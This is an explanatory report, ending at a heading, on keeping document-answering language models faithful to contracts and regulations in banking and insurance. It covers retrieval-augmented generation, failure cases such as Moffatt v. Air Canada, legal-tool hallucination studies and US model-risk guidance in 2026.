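# Keeping language models faithful to contracts and regulations in financial services

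## What it means to answer from the document

Banks and insurers use language models to answer questions about insurance policies, loan agreements, internal procedures and regulations. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. The right answer to a question about a contract is whatever that contract provides, however unusual its terms, but this training makes the model tend towards more usual ones.

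A language model can state many facts from its training without consulting a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. It blends many sources, with no reliable record of which term belonged to which insurer. It also stops at the date of training and seldom includes a firm's private contracts. A model asked how long a home can stand empty before insurance cover lapses will probably give a common figure, which is reasonable for a general question but may be wrong for a customer's particular policy.

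### From question to cited answer

The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): searching a document store for relevant passages and giving them to the model with the question. Alam, Zaman and Miraz (2025), in *AstuteRAG-FQA*, present it as a way past the limits of a model whose knowledge stays fixed after training, which matters in finance because rates, rules and client circumstances keep changing. Details vary from one system to the next, but the usual sequence runs like this:

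1. Staff choose the documents that the system may use and load them into a store. Software splits each document into passages, often a clause or a paragraph long, and indexes them.
2. An employee or a customer types a question in ordinary language.
3. Search software compares the question with the index and picks out a handful of passages that come closest to it in wording or meaning.
4. The system joins these passages, the question and a standing instruction (typically to answer only from the passages) into a single text, the prompt.
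5. The model writes an answer. It still predicts word by word, but the passages now form part of the text from which it predicts.
6. The system displays the answer with references to the passages, so that the reader can open the source and compare.

The passages that reach the model in step four are the supplied documents. CU Times' *How AI Knowledge Assistants Help Credit Unions Deliver Better Member Service* (2026) describes a similar sequence from the user's side, and adds that these assistants tell users when a question falls outside their approved sources instead of making up an answer. The article has a promotional tone, and its claim is better read as a design goal. Nothing in step five forces the model to rely on the passages, and its parametric knowledge can also shape the next word.

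### An invented policy

A made-up household policy shows what can go wrong. All the figures are invented, including the one for the wider market.

The base wording, the standard booklet every customer receives, ends cover for water damage once the home has been unoccupied for 60 days. An endorsement, a separate page that changes the standard terms for this customer, cuts that to 21 days. Many other policies in this imaginary market allow 30. The customer goes away, and a pipe bursts on the 25th day. Does the policy pay?

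It does not, because 25 days is more than 21. A system that answers the question might give any of three periods:

| Period in the answer | Verdict on the claim | Likely origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Not covered (right) | The endorsement |
| 60 days | Covered (wrong) | The base wording, with the endorsement missed |
| 30 days | Covered (wrong) | Parametric knowledge |

The two wrong answers give the same verdict, so a tester who looked only at "covered" or "not covered" could not tell them apart, but they need different repairs. For the 60-day answer, the first thing to check is the search, which may never have found the endorsement, although the model may also have received both pages and failed to see that one changes the other. The 30-day answer suggests that the model fell back on what is common in the market, but a stray copy of another insurer's booklet in the document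 store could produce the same number. Ruling that out would require looking at the passages the model received.

The question about the unoccupied home is easy by the standards of financial questions. Alam and colleagues sort such questions into four levels. The first requires a fact that a source states outright, such as the current prime lending rate, and the second requires combining facts from several sources. The third requires applying a rule to a case, such as deciding whether a new derivatives product meets the Basel III capital standards for banks. The fourth requires expert judgement, such as how to adjust wealthy clients' portfolios. No document contains the answer to a fourth-level question, and documents can support only the facts behind a recommendation. The unoccupied home question falls somewhere around the second or third level, because answering it takes two passages, one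 comparison of numbers and the knowledge that an endorsement overrides a booklet.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if the supplied documents support every claim in it. It is correct if it agrees with the contract or rule actually in force. Alam and colleagues write the task of a financial RAG system as

f(Q, D) → A, subject to Cr

where Q is the question, D the data sources, A the answer and Cr the regulatory constraints. Faithfulness is a relation between A and the part of D that the search passed to the model. Correctness is a relation between A and the contract in force, and the formula has no letter for that. D holds only what somebody loaded into the store, which may be out of date or incomplete.

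So an answer can be faithful but incorrect. Suppose the search returns the base wording but misses the endorsement. The model replies that cover continues for 60 days and that the policy therefore pays. The text the model received supports every claim, but the customer still gets a wrong answer.

An answer can also be correct without support from the supplied documents. Another customer with the same policy asks whether it pays for ordinary wear and tear. The search returns only the clauses on unoccupied homes, and the model answers no, because household policies seldom do. Suppose that this policy does exclude wear and tear, on a page that the search did not return. The answer is correct, but a reader could not confirm it from its references. The model could also give the same answer to a customer whose unusual policy does cover wear and tear, and that answer would be wrong.

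Measurements also show that one system can be more faithful than another while being about equally correct. *RAGentA* (2025) tested a system that divides the work of RAG among several cooperating model-driven components, using 500 questions. A judge model, meaning a language model used to score the answers of another, compared each answer with a reference answer for correctness, on a scale from −1 to 2, and with the cited passages for faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new system scored about a tenth higher than ordinary RAG on faithfulness, 0.704 to 0.636, but only 0.835 to 0.826 on correctness, so a bank that measured only correctness would have seen little difference between them.

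Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's explanation of its answer matches the process that produced the answer. The literature on RAG draws on both senses. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, cites work on whether summaries are faithful to their source texts and work on whether models' explanations are faithful. A model could give an answer about the unoccupied home that the endorsement fully supports, yet give a misleading account of how it reached that answer.

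Most people first meet the looser term "hallucination", which covers any statement by a model that its supplied documents or the facts do not support. The wear-and-tear answer is a hallucination because the supplied documents do not support it, even though it is true. The 60-day answer is also a hallucination when the model has seen only the base wording, because it matches that wording but is factually wrong. Allianz, the German insurer, warns in an account of its staff chatbot, AllianzGPT, that models may present fabricated information confidently and insist on it when a user questions it. A confident tone is therefore not evidence that an answer is correct. The company relies on staff training, visible disclaimers and references down to the page number.

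A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied document and the model's parametric knowledge disagree, as with the endorsement's 21 days and the market's 30. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) distinguishes two errors that can follow. The model may rely on its parametric knowledge against the document, or it may accept a flawed document without question. According to the paper, earlier methods reduced the first error but increased the second, whereas its own method reduced the first by 6.8% and the second by 1.6% on average. It does so partly by letting the model keep high-quality parametric knowledge and reject passages that diverge from the question.

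That aim is sensible for encyclopaedia facts but transfers badly to contracts. If the parties agreed to a 21-day limit, then 21 days is correct even if 30 is more common, and the model has no better information. For a bank or insurer, the risk from the second error is a superseded or misfiled document. A model can rarely detect this from general knowledge, so people have to keep the document store in order. The first error has several causes in how developers train and instruct models, and it more directly defeats the purpose of supplying a document.

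A system should sometimes abstain, which means declining to answer because the supplied documents do not settle the question. If the burst pipe also soaked the house next door and the customer asks what the neighbour's insurer will pay, the customer's own policy does not contain the answer. A model could easily produce a plausible one anyway, but a useful system would decline and send the customer to someone who can find out.

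### What banks and insurers have built

The simplest use is a search tool for staff. Allianz's *How AI Underwriting Is Helping Insurance Experts Manage Complexity* describes BRIAN, which answers questions from underwriters, the people who decide which risks to insure and at what price. Allianz's British business has as many as 70 guidance documents, some of them 600 pages or longer, and underwriters could spend over two hours a week searching them. In a pilot, 190 users asked BRIAN nearly 3,000 questions, and 260 underwriters later used it in their daily work. BRIAN draws only on the uploaded guides and links each answer to the section it came from. Any checking is left to the underwriter who reads the answer.

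Lloyds Banking Group has a similar tool on a larger scale, called Athena, which searches 13,000 internal articles for customer service staff. FF News' *Lloyds Banking Group Accelerates Digital Transformation with AI-Powered Athena* reports that the average search time fell from 59 seconds to about 20. Customers are often waiting on the phone, so staff have little time to open the source. Smaller banks build such tools too. *b1BANK is getting AI into hands of employees* (McDonald, 2026) reports that b1BANK, an $8.2 billion bank in Louisiana and Texas, made its own small language model so that employees could ask about policies and procedures.

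At Bank of America, staff who serve business clients put the clients' questions to AskGPS, which covers more than 3,200 internal documents, including product guides and term sheets (summaries of a deal's main terms). Jarrett Bruhn of the bank told CIO Dive that before AskGPS, "we had standard library search to find documents, not answers". The tool saves up to an hour on a hard question, but it also removes a safeguard, because an employee who had to read the document would have seen its exact terms. Bank of America's *BofA’s New GenAI Assistant Transforms Global Payments Solutions* (2025) describes the tool as "trained on" the documents, while American Banker's *Bank of America bolsters its artificial intelligence toolkit* describes software that goes through them to produce its answers. The difference matters because training in the strict sense would turn the term sheets into parametric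 knowledge, with no passage to cite. However, companies often use "trained" loosely to mean RAG.

Contract review is a harder task, because the system has to compare two texts. *AI In the Next Phase*, by BNY, the American custody bank formerly known as BNY Mellon, describes a Contract Review Assistant that checks negotiated agreements against the bank's best practices and regulatory requirements. OpenAI (2025), whose models BNY uses, reports that the time needed for each review fell from four hours to one, which saves about 9,000 hours a year across more than 3,000 vendor agreements. In this task the model can properly use the usual terms as a yardstick, but they should come from BNY's written standard, supplied to the model, rather than from a general impression of what vendors accept. Several internal boards review each new use of AI before release, and Fortune's *How BNY's new AI tool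 Eliza is minting an army* (2024) reports that employees had to pass a two-hour session, which partly covered double-checking responses, before they could build their own tools. Neither BNY nor OpenAI says who signs off individual contract reviews.

Claims support is the application most similar to the unoccupied-home question. Allianz launched its Insurance Copilot for car claims in Austria in 2024 and later extended it to property. Allianz's *Smarter claims management, smoother settlements* explains that the tool summarises the claim and the contract, compares them, points out discrepancies and suggests next steps. The claims handler verifies this output and decides on cover and payment. Zurich similarly requires a qualified person to review the final decision whenever AI influences cover or claims, according to *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation*. However, Allianz's *For People.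 For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with full automation. These are simple, frequent claims, and the system passes uncertain ones to human experts.

In customer chat, no employee stands between the model and the customer. FStech's *Lloyds pilots agentic AI assistant for mobile customers* reports that Lloyds had 7,000 of its staff test a financial assistant in its mobile app ahead of a customer launch planned for early 2026. The assistant can hand users over to human experts, but the customer sees its answer first and may act on it before anyone at the bank knows that it was wrong. Courts have begun to rule on such cases.

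Most of the figures these firms publish measure time saved. Lloyds is a partial exception. Banking Exchange's *Lloyds Says GenAI Delivered £50m of Value in 2025* reports that the bank's assistant for its own staff resolves around 90% of personnel queries correctly at first contact. That figure measures correctness but not how many of the answers were supported by a document.

### Model risk management

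Financial firms already decide whether to trust a model through model risk management (MRM), in which they list, validate, approve and monitor the models they rely on. In validation, people independent of the developers check that a model is fit for its stated use. For the unoccupied home, a validator might check whether the system finds endorsements and what it does when one contradicts the booklet. MRM developed around statistical models such as credit scores, and its fit with language models is unsettled. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* recounts that revised US guidance of 17 April 2026 replaced SR 11-7, on which banks had long based their MRM, and left out generative AI, which includes language models. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks. A framework from the Office of the Comptroller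 of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has since given examiners a basis for evaluating banks' use of "Super Intelligence" (SI), the term US federal agencies adopted in autumn 2026 for what most people call AI. One component extends MRM to these systems.

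## Documented failures and who bore the cost

Model risk managers have few public failures to study. The best documented case involves an airline, and most of the bank cases involve older chatbots or staff using a faulty script. The strongest evidence on language models that answer from retrieved documents comes from academic tests of commercial legal research products in 2024.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

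The main source is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that Air Canada offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, which said the policy did not apply to requests made after the trip.

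Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week, but staff said the airline did not allow late applications. Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat to an employee, who admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. A year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest covering interest and fees.

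Moffatt won the claim for negligent misrepresentation by showing that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

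Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. The defence failed for lack of evidence, so the tribunal did not decide whether a contract term could override a chatbot's answer.

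PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the chatbot's answer as an AI hallucination. The tribunal made no such finding, because Air Canada provided no information about how the software worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was more likely an older scripted bot than a language model with supplied documents.

The reasoning still extends easily to a bank or an insurer, because the duty of care arose from the ordinary relationship between a service provider and a consumer and did not depend on air travel. The decision has little formal authority because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. But Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which suggests that a court could reach the same result without a new principle.

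The reliance requirement would matter a great deal in insurance. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells the customer in the unoccupied-home example that cover continues for 60 days. If the customer asked before leaving, and would otherwise have come home by the 21st day, the wrong answer led to the loss and the claim resembles Moffatt's. If the customer asked only after the pipe burst, the answer caused no loss, although it might have raised false hopes. The insurer could also produce the contract, which Air Canada failed to do, and the contract might say that only a written endorsement can change the cover. *Moffatt* leaves open whether such a clause would defeat a claim by a customer who had relied on the insurer's own chatbot.

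### The record inside finance

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms, and publishes its decisions. In a submission to a regulator's review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) wrote that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI", although a recent survey had found that about three-quarters of UK firms were using AI.

The closest case to a misstated contract term is the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5588875*. A NatWest customer complained that call handlers and Cora, the bank's digital assistant, had given him incorrect and conflicting information in July 2024. NatWest identified 43 issues, responded to 19 points and upheld four. It paid him £200, which the ombudsman considered fair. The errors described in the decision concerned the complaints process, such as how long a complaint would take, rather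 than account terms. The decision does not describe how Cora worked or identify which errors came from it.

In other cases, the chatbot failed to answer at all. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4835349* concerns a disabled NatWest customer who asked a chatbot in September 2023 how to add a QR code to his wallet. The chatbot did not understand the question, and it neither logged his complaint nor passed him to a person. NatWest later explained that the chatbot responded only to specific wording, which suggests an older scripted design. The bank had paid him £160, and the ombudsman awarded another £140. Virgin Money's chatbot scolded a customer who had used the bank's name. The bank told Fortune (2025) that this was one of its older chatbots and was already due for improvement.

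In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5940602*, a Halifax customer said the bank's chat service had given him incorrect information in June 2025 while he was trying to dispute a payment. Halifax offered him £50, which he accepted at the time. The case is weak evidence about AI because "chat service" could mean either software or a human employee.

In January 2025 a Barclays employee read a customer a standard script for people opening certain products. The customer noticed that it was inaccurate and said it had been wrong for ten years. Barclays agreed that the script contained an error and promised to amend it. According to the UK Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5671811*, the customer was due no compensation because the script had not misled him. If a bank loaded such a script into its document store, a language model could faithfully repeat the error to every customer who asked,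 citing an official source.

American evidence from the same period is broader but no more relevant. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reviewed the market and the customer complaints it had received. Its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, found that all ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots, and cited an estimate that about 37% of the US population had interacted with one in 2022. Much of the industry still used simple bots with preset replies. The complaints describe customers stuck in loops, unable to reach a person or waiting on disputes that nobody had opened. One customer expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept "sending me in circles" on the day a payment was due.

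None of the complaints quoted in the CFPB's report concerns a misquoted contract term. The CFPB warned that language models can give wrong answers, and that a bank may break the law if the information is legally required to be accurate. But its evidence of such errors came from studies and tests of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The CFPB also said the report was not intended to impose any obligations.

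Invented sources in British financial disputes appear mostly in the complaints themselves. Consumers use general chatbots to write to banks and to the ombudsman, and some of the letters cite laws, regulations or earlier decisions that do not exist. From a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of the replies it received to its initial assessments. Some professional representatives had answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple inaccuracies. Caseworkers must check all of this, which takes up the ombudsman's time and makes other people wait longer for a decision. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* advises consumers to learn their rights from reputable sources before asking a chatbot to draft anything.

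None of these cases clearly shows a bank's or insurer's language model misstating a contract it had been given. That is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because several things keep them out of public view. A customer has to notice the mistake, which usually means already knowing the rule, as the Barclays customer did, or losing money, as Moffatt did. When an employee passes on a model's wrong answer, it looks like the employee's own mistake. Firms can also settle small complaints before anyone publishes a decision, and admitting a systematic error might invite claims from every customer who received the same answer. Published decisions deal with whether the firm treated the customer fairly and may not explain the technology's role. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the regulator to make firms tell both the ombudsman and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome.

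### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research tools use RAG, much like the systems that banks use for policies and procedures. In 2023 and 2024, the vendor LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions to three products and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so they could not pick the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned matters that vary by jurisdiction or had changed over time. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers scored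 every answer by hand. An additional scorer independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, and correct answers with proper citations counted as accurate.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
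|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but retrieval did not come close to eliminating errors. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was as low as that of Lexis+ AI mainly because it left most questions without a full answer. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported that when Ask Practical Law AI did answer fully, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+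 AI. A bank that compares two assistants by error rate alone could similarly overlook that one makes few errors because it fully answers few questions.

The vendors objected to the study. Its first version had tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides and templates, and critics considered this the wrong product for the task. The researchers answered that the company had refused their requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawSites (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters then granted access, and that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at almost twice the rate of its rival. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company also argued that such studies should be done in partnership with the industry.

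LexisNexis defended its slogan by saying that it covered linked citations, which is a narrower promise than it sounds. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. The link worked, but the case did not support the answer. Many of the banking tools described earlier also rely on linked references, which are useful only if somebody reads the linked passages.

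The study has limits as a guide to finance. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they do not present their percentages as the error rate in everyday work. The products they tested searched large collections of cases, statutes or legal guides, whereas a question about one insurance policy involves far less text. They also judged answers against the law in force, and suggest that a study of contract analysis should check answers against the supplied text instead. However, all the tested systems struggled with hierarchies in which one text overrides another, and this difficulty carries over directly to finance. An endorsement overrides an insurance booklet, just as a court ruling may overturn an earlier one.

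No public retest of the same products followed. *VLAIR* (2025), from the American AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with web search on 200 legal research questions. The products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy when they gave an answer, and all four outscored lawyers working without generative AI. The legal products had almost no advantage in accuracy over ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average on questions that spanned several jurisdictions.

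These results suggest real progress since 2024, although the questions and scoring differed too much for a direct comparison. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore make the industry's tools look better than they are. Models have improved greatly since both tests, so the kinds of error found are now a better guide than the percentages.

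### Five causes of a wrong answer

The cases and tests together provide an example of each of the main ways in which an answer about a document can go wrong.

| Cause | Documented example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated document | Barclays staff read customers an inaccurate script | Telephone script |
| Missed clause or passage | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term | Language model with retrieved documents |
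| Parametric knowledge | Unable to find a particular judgment or law, ChatGPT answered from what it already knew | General chatbot with web search |
| Misread clause or passage | Westlaw's tool stated that collateral taken by a lender counts as a return of the loan money; the case it cited held the opposite | Language model with retrieved documents |
| Invented source | Consumers' complaints cited laws that do not exist | General chatbots |

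*Moffatt* does not clearly fit any row. The chatbot's text contradicted the airline's own page, but it is unknown whether somebody wrote the text wrongly, failed to update it or left out a condition.

The mix of causes can differ sharply between products of similar design. Magesh and colleagues compared each legal tool's answers with the documents it listed as retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors, which include misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. These shares are estimates because one answer could have several causes and the researchers could not see exactly which text had reached the model.

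Documents that were real but did not apply, such as overruled cases, contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 23% of those from Westlaw. The Westlaw tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard left the invalid rule in the answer but removed the citation that could have alerted users to the error. A bank that blocks references to superseded documents could create the same problem unless it also keeps their text from the model.

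Parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training, is the hardest cause of error to establish from outside. The study suggests that a model may have seen far more training text about a general rule than about an exception to it, and may follow its training over the retrieved document. The 30-day answer in the unoccupied-home example would be an error of this kind, unless the figure came from another insurer's booklet. Even an error that looks invented can come from a retrieved document. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and the researchers found that the claim probably came from a 1996 court case the tool had retrieved.

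### Who pays

In the cases where a firm accepted or lost a claim, it paid the customer itself, and the sums were small, so insurance matters mainly when the same error affects thousands of customers. PYMNTS reports that insurers, along with courts and regulators, are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invent. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A customer's purely financial loss from a misquoted term would more often fall under a firm's professional liability policy, so a bank should check the wording of that policy first. Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to back a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. Under such a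 policy, the firm would still pay for errors within the rate the insurer had already accepted.

Banks have moved to make customers responsible for the outside AI agents they allow to log in and act on their accounts. Under terms that Wells Fargo introduced on 24 November 2026, customers are responsible for what such an agent does, even when it makes a mistake, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from three more large banks. These terms are consistent with *Moffatt*, where a company was held responsible for the chatbot it put on its website. Disputes will be harder to settle when a customer's agent acts on a wrong answer from the bank's own chatbot. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked for clear rules on keeping records and handling disputes when two such systems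 deal with each other without a person involved.

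## What US regulators ask

American banks and insurers answer to several regulators, which treated generative AI differently in 2026. In April the three federal banking agencies left it out of their guidance on model risk management (MRM). In September an association of state bank supervisors included it in a manual for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing it. All three documents are guidance, which describes what a regulator considers sound practice or what its examiners may look at. Guidance doesn't bind banks the way a rule does, but they usually follow it because they will face those examiners again.

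### The pattern set in 2011

SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued on 4 April 2011, was the main reference for fifteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. *SR 11-7*, a page in an AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes the guidance as covering the development, validation and governance of models.

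SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for harm when people base decisions on incorrect or misused model outputs. Developers were to state a model's purpose, test the model and record its limits. Reviewers who were independent of the developers and had enough standing to force changes were then to provide informed criticism, or "effective challenge". The board and senior management were responsible for the policies governing this work, and the bank was to keep an inventory of its models.

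Validation combined a review of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Some of these suit an assistant that answers from documents much better than others. Conceptual soundness means that a model's design makes sense for its purpose. The validator of a credit-scoring model can ask why income is an input and how much weight it has, but a bank that rents a language model from a vendor cannot explain in the same way why the model wrote "21 days". Ongoing monitoring is also harder when the vendor can change the model without the bank's involvement.

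Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones. It also works well for language models, arguably better than for credit models. A tester can immediately check an answer in the unoccupied-home example against the endorsement, but may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

It was also unclear whether a language model met SR 11-7's definition of a model. The guidance applied to quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, such as a probability of default. A bank could have argued that a language model fell outside this definition because its answer about an insurance policy is text, or inside it because it calculates probabilities for each next word.

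### The exclusion of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the cover letter to SR 26-2, attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies also dropped a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk management. In a news release, the OCC (2026) linked the revision to a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

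The revised guidance keeps much of the 2011 approach. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a comparison of the old and new texts by the consultancy Management Solutions, notes that validation keeps its three components, with more emphasis on the quality of a review and less on strict organisational independence. The principles also still apply to vendors' products. But the definition of a model is narrower, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it.

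The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance in a footnote. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". (Agentic AI takes actions, such as making a payment, as well as producing text.) According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the agencies also said that a bank's existing governance practices should inform its controls for the excluded tools. Each bank therefore has to work out which of its practices apply.

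Together, the definition and the exclusion leave most chatbots outside the guidance. An older scripted bot, like the one NatWest's customer struggled with, follows fixed rules and is probably not a model. A chatbot built on a language model is generative AI, which the guidance excludes. The search software in a RAG system is harder to classify, but a bank could reasonably treat it as a model because it is not generative in itself and often ranks passages by a numerical score. The bank could then draw on federal guidance when testing whether the search finds the endorsement, but it would have none written for testing whether the language model reads the endorsement correctly.

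The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. b1BANK, with $8.2 billion in assets, is well below that threshold.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the OCC's bulletin states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". However, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), failings serious enough to count as legal violations or unsafe or unsound practices can still lead to supervisory action. Some summaries make the guidance sound stricter than it is. FindKnowDo, for example, reports that the agencies "required" validation of vendors' models, although the guidance disclaims all prescriptive requirements.

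The bulletin also announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on MRM and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Such a request invites comments from banks and the public, often before an agency writes new guidance. News coverage up to early December 2026 gave no clear sign that the agencies had issued the request.

### The dispute over the exclusion

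Supporters of the exclusion argue that the old framework did not suit language models. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts this part of their argument, contending that rigid application of the framework to these models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed careful deployment. This is plausible given the difficulty of showing conceptual soundness, since a bank could spend months trying to document the internal logic of a vendor's model that it could not inspect.

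Regulators also signalled that generative and agentic AI were progressing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, Stanley reports. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. Lighter regulation is easier to justify for a tool that helps employees find a procedure than for a chatbot that tells customers what their contracts provide. The pace of change alone is a weaker argument against issuing guidance, because regulators can revise guidance, and Singapore's guidelines do address generative AI.

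Critics of the exclusion object mainly to the lack of a replacement. The American Banker article supports removing a framework that did not fit, but sees a risk in removing it "without replacing it". It also warns banks against relying on the word "guidance". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress review and overturn new rules. On this view, banks can infer little from the label about what examiners will expect, and examiners will still ask how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its generative AI.

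Examiners were asking such questions within two months. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and sanctions screening. Supervisors also asked about vendors and their subcontractors, the protection of client data, human oversight, plans for failures and "kill switches" that shut a system down. One of the newspaper's sources said that AI came up in every bank examination. These questions are more about control over a system than the accuracy of its answers, but they show that the exclusion did not exempt banks from scrutiny.

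Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two camps in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. Harker argues that examiners already have some tools for ensuring that AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance stopped short of rules.

The dispute also reached Congress, where state attorneys general wanted lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That appeal was about AI-enabled threats to banks, so it only indirectly supports the view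 that banks need more guidance on their own assistants.

The gap seems real but fairly narrow for answers from documents. A bank could still compare its assistant's answers with the contracts, as the old outcomes analysis would have suggested, but it had no regulator's view of how much testing is enough, how independent the testers should be or how many errors are tolerable.

### The state examiners' playbook

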